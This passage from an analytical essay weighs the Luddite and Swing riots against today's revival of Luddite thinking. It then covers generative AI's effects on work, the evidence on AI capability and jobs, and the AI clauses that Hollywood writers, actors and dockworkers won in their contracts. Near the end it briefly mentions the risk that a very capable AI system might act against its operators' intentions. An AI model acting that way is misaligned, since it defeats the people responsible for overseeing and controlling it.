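Historians also disagree about how long the pause lasted. Acemoglu and Johnson compare several estimates of real wage growth between 1770 and 1833, which run from 8 to 40 per cent depending on the wages and prices used. Even the highest is only about half a per cent a year. All the main series show little or no growth until well into the 1810s, and growth starts later if one uses Allen's prices. Weavers' pay collapses whichever prices one uses.

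### A lifetime and a century

The strongest case against the Luddites is what happened afterwards. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Joachim Voth report in *Rage against the machines* (2018) that output per head in most industrialised countries has grown more than tenfold over the past 200 years, while the full-time working year has shrunk from about 3,500 hours to about 2,000. Machines made clothing cheap and eventually made most people far richer than any weaver of the golden age. If workers in 1812 had stopped the power loom for good, their descendants would have been poorer.

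None of this helped the weavers. Someone who was twenty in 1800 was fifty in 1830, when weavers' pay was still falling and wages elsewhere had barely started to rise. Mokyr and two colleagues, who are more optimistic about technology than Merchant is, concede that by many estimates wages took "longer than an average working lifetime" to catch up with productivity. So the weavers were right about their own prospects, even though economists who praise mechanisation are right about its effects over the century. People who call the Luddites foolish usually cite those long-run effects, which don't show that the weavers misjudged what would happen to them.

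Acemoglu and Johnson think Britain could at least have treated the weavers much better and still had the long-term gains. They start with David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, who told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' distress persuaded him, although nobody has found the moment when it did.

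In their account, a machine can raise output per worker without raising wages, because employers decide whether to hire by what one more worker would add, which may be very little once a machine does the task. Workers gain if the machine creates enough demand for other labour, as spinning machines did for weavers, or if new technology creates new kinds of work, as the railways did later. Even then, they need the power to claim a share of the gains. British workers had little such power until the second half of the nineteenth century, when more of them could vote and unions could bargain.

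This is a plausible explanation of why the pause ended. But new kinds of work, wider voting rights and stronger unions arrived at roughly the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The history does suggest that workers had no guarantee of a share, and Acemoglu and Johnson think the same is true of AI. They think it could create new tasks, but that if employers use it mainly for automation and surveillance, the effect on labour could be as bad as in Ricardo's time or worse.

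### Did the Luddites win anything?

Mueller wrote in his review that many mill owners gave in to Luddite demands on pay and conditions to protect their machines or their lives, but he gave no figures. Nottinghamshire is the most likely place for such concessions, because the knitters there were bargaining over terms. Any gains in Lancashire disappeared quickly, since weavers' pay fell steadily throughout the period.

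Bellafiore replies that the Luddites "lost handily", which makes them a strange model for a new movement. Karpf defends their legacy by pointing out that Parliament repealed its ban on unions within about a decade. That is true, but the timing alone doesn't show that the Luddites caused it.

### The Swing riots

English farm workers mounted a larger revolt against machines in 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from the husk, had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Starting in Kent that August, labourers burned barns, sent threats signed "Captain Swing" and broke machines. By the end of the year they had attacked 514 threshing machines. The riots spread to 45 counties before the army suppressed them. The courts passed 252 death sentences, but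 the authorities carried out few of them.

Mokyr and his colleagues argue that historians have "greatly exaggerated" the part fear of machines played in both the Luddite and the Swing risings. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested this for Swing. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, usually because a farm was for sale, and added machines listed in agricultural surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in those without a known machine and 26.1 per cent in those with one.

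That comparison could mislead, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected machine purchases but had no separate connection with riots, and chose soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on Britain's heavy clay, which was hard to work. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. The heavy-soil parishes also had fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had been about as violent as other places before 1830.

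By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, against about 0.4 in a simple comparison. The larger number probably overstates the effect of a single machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them, so each recorded machine may stand for several unrecorded ones. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The result is good evidence that machines helped to cause the Swing riots. Some Luddites, however, broke machines that were older than they were, and the result doesn't settle Mokyr's point about them.

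The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, presumably because workers could leave for other jobs. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers once kept animals. These results, which Caprettini and Voth call suggestive, fit the history of spinning, where attacks on machines stopped after 1779 because weaving employed people who had lost their work.

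Whether the riots kept the machines out matters even more for the revival. In the abstract of their working paper, Caprettini and Voth (2017) wrote that adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in areas affected by the riots. They repeated the claim in a 2018 policy brief, adding that farmers there avoided other new machines as well. The article they published in 2020 contains no such result, and its data on threshing machines stop in July 1830, before the first riot. Caprettini and Voth may have cut the result to fit a journal that publishes short papers, so its absence doesn't prove it wrong. But the published article can't be cited as proof that machine-breaking delayed the adoption of machines, because it didn't test this. Even a real slowdown could have another cause, since farmers in poor districts with plenty of cheap labour had less reason to buy machines.

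The riots may have achieved more through politics. Caprettini and Voth cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck that links the riots to the Great Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote but still left most working men without it.

### Which side the government took

Both revolts ended when the government sent in soldiers. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that governments had long decided whether labour-saving machines spread. Before the Industrial Revolution, rulers often blocked them because they feared unrest among workers who lost their jobs. Britain's government came to side with the manufacturers, partly because merchants and industrialists had gained political influence, and partly because a country that refused machines risked falling behind its rivals. Bellafiore draws a similar lesson from Merchant's book, writing that nothing about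 the machines themselves settled the Luddites' fight and that nobody knows who would have won if the state had stayed out.

One of Merchant's own stories supports Frey but also shows the limits of a ruler's power. Elizabeth I is said to have refused a patent for William Lee's stocking frame, which Delton's review calls a mechanised loom, because it would make beggars of her poor subjects. Her refusal did not keep the frame out of England for good, and the Nottinghamshire knitters later earned their living on it.

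Frey's argument therefore gives the revival only partial support. Mueller borrows examples of policies to slow automation from Frey, but the "trap" in Frey's title is the poverty of societies that keep blocking machines. Frey would prefer governments to help people who lose their work, so that they have less reason to resist. Caprettini and Voth likewise recommend alternative jobs or a guaranteed minimum income. The Luddites had little chance of winning such help from Parliament, because fewer than one in ten British men could vote.

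## What the revival says about generative AI and what unions have won

Mueller's book and Sadowski's first Luddite essay both came out before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then, the revival's writers have had to apply their ideas to generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code. They claim that owners want AI to replace workers altogether, that much AI relies on hidden workers, that investment far exceeds demand, and that employers use AI to cut pay even where it works badly. The claims that depend on AI working badly have held up least well. Hollywood writers and American dockworkers have won contract terms on new technology without calling themselves Luddites.

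### The perpetual value machine

Sadowski calls AI the latest attempt to build a "perpetual value machine", which he told Hendrix would produce unlimited surplus value without any labour. Surplus value is Marx's term for the value workers produce beyond their wages. Employers need workers to produce it, but workers want wages and time off. Sadowski thinks the hope of doing without workers drives much of the investment in AI, and he considers the quest quixotic.

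Crane gives two reasons why it can't succeed. The first is that even the most advanced models need some human input, because nobody can rely on them otherwise. Better models could prove that wrong. The second is that capital is only accumulated surplus labour, so if labour became worthless, capital would too. This follows from Marx's theory of value, so no test of a model could refute it. But the theory doesn't rule out a firm replacing its whole staff with software and still making a profit, which a Marxist could explain as value drawn from workers elsewhere in the economy.

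In January 2025, Sadowski also told Hendrix that consumer demand came nowhere near justifying the spending on AI, which Goldman Sachs expected to approach a trillion dollars within several years. He thought technology firms and management consultants were creating the demand themselves by telling businesses they would be left behind. Workers similarly told Merchant that their managers ordered them to use AI for fear of missing out. By July 2026, Merchant told Bateman, some companies thought their AI spending had got out of hand.

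But counting consumers is the wrong way to measure demand for a machine that replaces labour, because its customers are employers, including those who overspend on it. It is harder to know whether employers will keep buying at prices that repay the investors. Merchant thinks nobody can tell yet, because AI companies have so much funding that they don't have to operate like ordinary businesses.

### Hidden workers and hype

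Sadowski coined the term "Potemkin AI" for systems sold as automatic that depend on hidden human labour, and set out the idea in Real Life's *Potemkin AI* before ChatGPT existed. His model is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton of 1770 with a chess master hidden inside. Modern examples include Facebook's assistant M, which relied on people, and SpinVox, a voicemail transcription service accused of doing the same. Companies do this for profit, since investors pay more for software than for low-paid staff. Governments can also gain power from it, because people who believe a tireless machine is watching them will behave accordingly.

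Sadowski wrote that the problem was the hype around AI and the goals behind its development, not necessarily AI itself or whether it worked. He also warns against "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its technology and adds only that the result is bad.

The technology journalist Casey Newton divided critics into those who think AI is fake and those who think it is real and dangerous, and argued that the first group no longer responded to evidence. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf argued that AI is real but the hype is manufactured, and recommended a reply by Edward Ongweso. Ongweso, whose newsletter profile describes him as an "evangelical Luddite" (Newsletterly's *Edward Ongweso Jr*), complained that Newton relied on stories about consumer behaviour and treated questions about OpenAI's finances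 with suspicion.

Other left-wing critics think the argument about hype misses the point. Blix, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, argues that calling something hype only makes a technical claim about whether it works, and that removing the hype would leave the political projects behind AI untouched. In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to separate AI that works from AI that doesn't. The New Republic's review, *AI Scams Are the Point*, similarly argues that they neglect who controls AI. A police force may want a prediction system because it justifies what officers already do, whether or not the predictions are any good.

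### How well AI does the work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. But the same month, the research group Epoch AI reported that it had tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. Both results can be right, since a client buying a single piece of work may accept what a specialist employer would send back.

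"Potemkin AI" is therefore a poor description of the leading models, though it still fits a company that passes off human work as software. People still build these models, often in bad conditions. The New Republic cites Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that many firms that label data for AI have recruited prisoners and people in refugee camps. That is a serious objection to how companies make AI, but the finished model can still take over somebody's job. Crane's argument from unreliability is also weaker than it was, although Epoch's result gives it some support.

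The claims about motive and control don't depend on AI working badly. If anything, they matter more when it works well, because an owner can do more with it. The warning about criti-hype still gives critics a useful reason to check what companies say, but continuing to discount claims that check out is a bad habit.

### Pay, status and jobs

Merchant mainly argues that managers can use AI against workers long before it can match them. Merchant has collected accounts from hundreds of workers for a newsletter series called "AI Killed My Job", and told Bateman that these workers are partly self-selected. Illustrators and copywriters report losing the most work in material the public never sees, such as pictures for internal presentations, where companies will accept noticeably worse quality. Many translators now check a machine's output, and managers pay them less because they say checking takes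 less skill, which is a classic form of deskilling. Managers can also simply mention AI when staff ask for a raise or try to organise.

Some of these managers may be bluffing. Merchant cites a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that many companies engage in "AI washing", blaming AI for layoffs they might have wanted anyway. But if AI can eventually do a whole job well, employers won't need the badly paid checker either. Workers would then have less to bargain with, because a strike does little harm to an employer who can manage without the strikers. Merchant's diagnosis would still hold, but unions, the usual remedy, would find it harder to help.

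The best evidence that AI has already reduced employment concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The November 2025 version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed work, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

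In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found no clear disruption. They measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole American economy had changed since ChatGPT's release. It had changed only a little faster than when the internet arrived, and the shift began before ChatGPT was released.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. People in their early twenties in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce, so their losses could be real but hardly affect the national mix of occupations. The Stanford result could still have other causes, such as the slump in technology hiring after interest rates rose in 2022. Both studies describe the labour market before most of the rise in the Remote Labor Index.

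Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted mainly by employing fewer people rather than cutting pay, which seems to count against Merchant's claim about pay. But their study used payroll records, which leave out most of the freelancers who tell Merchant that their rates have collapsed. Nobody has yet tested his claim on freelancers, the workers it fits best.

### The Hollywood writers' strike

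On 2 May 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) began a 148-day strike. It represented about 11,500 film and television writers and, as Brookings explains, bargained with all the major studios at once. AI was one of several issues, along with pay. ChatGPT had been released five months earlier, and according to Fortune (2023) the studios said it was too early to negotiate over AI and wanted to wait until 2026.

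The writers worried that studios would use AI to cut their pay. A studio could generate a draft with AI and hire a writer only to revise it, as *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains, and revision pays much less than original work. Brookings puts the 2023 minimum for an original high-budget screenplay at just over $160,000. Under the 2026 contract, the minimum is only $57,500 even for a "page one" rewrite, which replaces nearly everything in a script. Mike Schur, a television writer on the guild's bargaining committee, had a bigger fear that the studios might say "we don't need you" before the next negotiations.

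The strike's AI clauses deal mainly with the first of these fears. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guidance page for members, lists them:

- AI is not a writer, and nothing it produces counts as literary material.
- If a company gives a writer an unpublished AI script, it must pay and credit that person as the first writer, not as a reviser.
- A company must tell writers when material it gives them contains AI output.
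- Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't make them use it.
- The guild keeps the right to argue that training AI on writers' work is illegal.

Under these terms, studios can still use AI scripts, but they can't save money by paying a writer less to fix one. This is clever because the guild doesn't have to judge how good the machine is. The terms do much less about Schur's fear, since a rule on writers' pay wouldn't help if a studio could film an AI script without hiring a writer at all. The deal also didn't stop studios from training AI on scripts they own.

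The companies also agreed to meet the guild regularly about AI. In 2025 Written By, the guild's magazine, reported that the guild had met every major studio and had seen no evidence that studios were generating scripts with AI or assigning writers to work on AI material. This is encouraging, but the report comes from one side and relies partly on what studios disclose. Studios may also have held back only because the models of the time wrote poor scripts.

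Writers still lost a lot of work. Television writing jobs fell by 42 per cent to 1,819 in the 2023–24 season, according to TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes*. The WGA blamed the decline of cable, a retreat from streaming series and the studios' slowness to settle the strike. AI clauses don't protect writers from a fall in commissions. American film and video production employed 289,000 people in October 2022 and 185,200 in February 2026, according to preliminary Bureau of Labor Statistics figures.

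### The 2026 contract

The guild settled its next contract without a strike. Screen Daily reported that members approved it by 4,282 votes to 456, though about 9,000 had voted in 2023. The contract runs for four years instead of the usual three. The main gain was at least $321 million in extra contributions to the guild's health fund.

The contract keeps the 2023 terms on AI and adds one. According to the WGA's summary, companies must notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but it has no right to a payment. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI, which seems right. The guild's position on training is awkward because the studios, not the writers, own the copyright in the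 scripts, so it has had to urge the studios to defend property they may prefer to license.

The four-year term may prove the larger concession, because these clauses will apply until May 2030 and the Remote Labor Index shows how much AI can improve in little more than a year.

### Actors and dockworkers

The actors' union went further in its 2026 contract. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that producers may use an AI performer only if it brings "significant additional value" over a live actor or a digital capture of one. Union leaders expect this and other terms to keep AI actors rare, but much will depend on how people interpret "significant".

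Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won a firmer limit on automation. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract in February 2025. The contract keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and allows partly automated equipment with staffing guarantees. The dockworkers restrict which machines employers can use, as the Yorkshire croppers tried to do, while the screenwriters, like the Nottinghamshire knitters, mostly bargain over the terms of use. Employers also can't move a port to escape its workforce, which gives dockworkers bargaining power that few people threatened by AI have.

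Neither the writers' guild nor the dockworkers' union has campaigned under the Luddite name. The word doesn't appear in the WGA's guidance on AI, its contract summary or Written By's article. The Luddite label for the Hollywood strikes came from Merchant. The comparison is reasonable, but the strikes are evidence that unions can bargain over machines, not that the revival persuaded them to.

### Who pays for the protection

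One objection to such contracts is that they protect people who already have the jobs. Staffing guarantees at ports can raise the price of imported goods for everyone. A beginner who could write a saleable script with AI's help needs the company's consent to use AI. The guild also agreed to raise the earnings needed for health coverage from $46,759 to $53,773 in July 2027, which will hurt writers who barely qualify now. In the guild's defence, many members' contributions don't cover the cost of their care, and all members would suffer if the health fund went bankrupt.

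Bateman put the consumer's case to Merchant with the example of interpreters. They are skilled but expensive, and they tire so quickly that a client sometimes needs two. A good translation device would help people who can't afford that. Merchant agreed, and had used one to order food in Japan. A tourist who translates a menu this way doesn't take work from an interpreter. Where AI does displace an existing trade, Merchant admitted he didn't know how to balance workers' interests against consumers', beyond giving workers a real say in how employers introduce it.

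Merchant did mention a proposal from the Luddites' time to tax the extra cloth that machines produced and spend part of the money on supporting workers. This would answer the objection better than a ban, because consumers would still get most of the benefit of the machines. Mueller's decelerationism is more vulnerable to the objection. If AI speeds up medical research, for example, slowing AI down would harm patients, who have no say in labour negotiations. The screenwriters' clauses avoid this problem because they govern how studios use AI, not its development.

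### Dangers beyond work

Writers in the revival do discuss the dangers of AI in war and surveillance, though some critics think the revival neglects dangers outside the workplace. The New Republic's review faults Narayanan and Kapoor for leaving out the military, which paid for the Perceptron, an early pattern-recognition machine, in 1958. Merchant told Bateman that warnings about China overtaking America in AI were at least 90 per cent specious, and that he worried much more about armies that use AI to choose targets. A person who approves a machine's choice of target may feel less responsible for the killing, even if the machine is inaccurate. Bateman replied that if AI keeps improving, it could still matter which country has the better military systems, and Merchant didn't really answer this.

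The criticism is fairer about the risk that a very capable system might act against its operators' intentions. The New Republic's review describes concern about the existential threat from AI as "hysteria". The idea of criti-hype makes such concern easy to dismiss, because AI companies issue these warnings themselves and may profit from sounding powerful, but that doesn't make the warnings false.

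Public support for slowing AI may come more from concern about safety than from the revival's concerns about work. The 85 per cent support that Mueller cited for limiting automation comes from a 2017 Pew poll. A 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, is better evidence that Americans would accept slower progress. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. But the pollsters didn't ask whether people wanted slower development to give workers time to organise.
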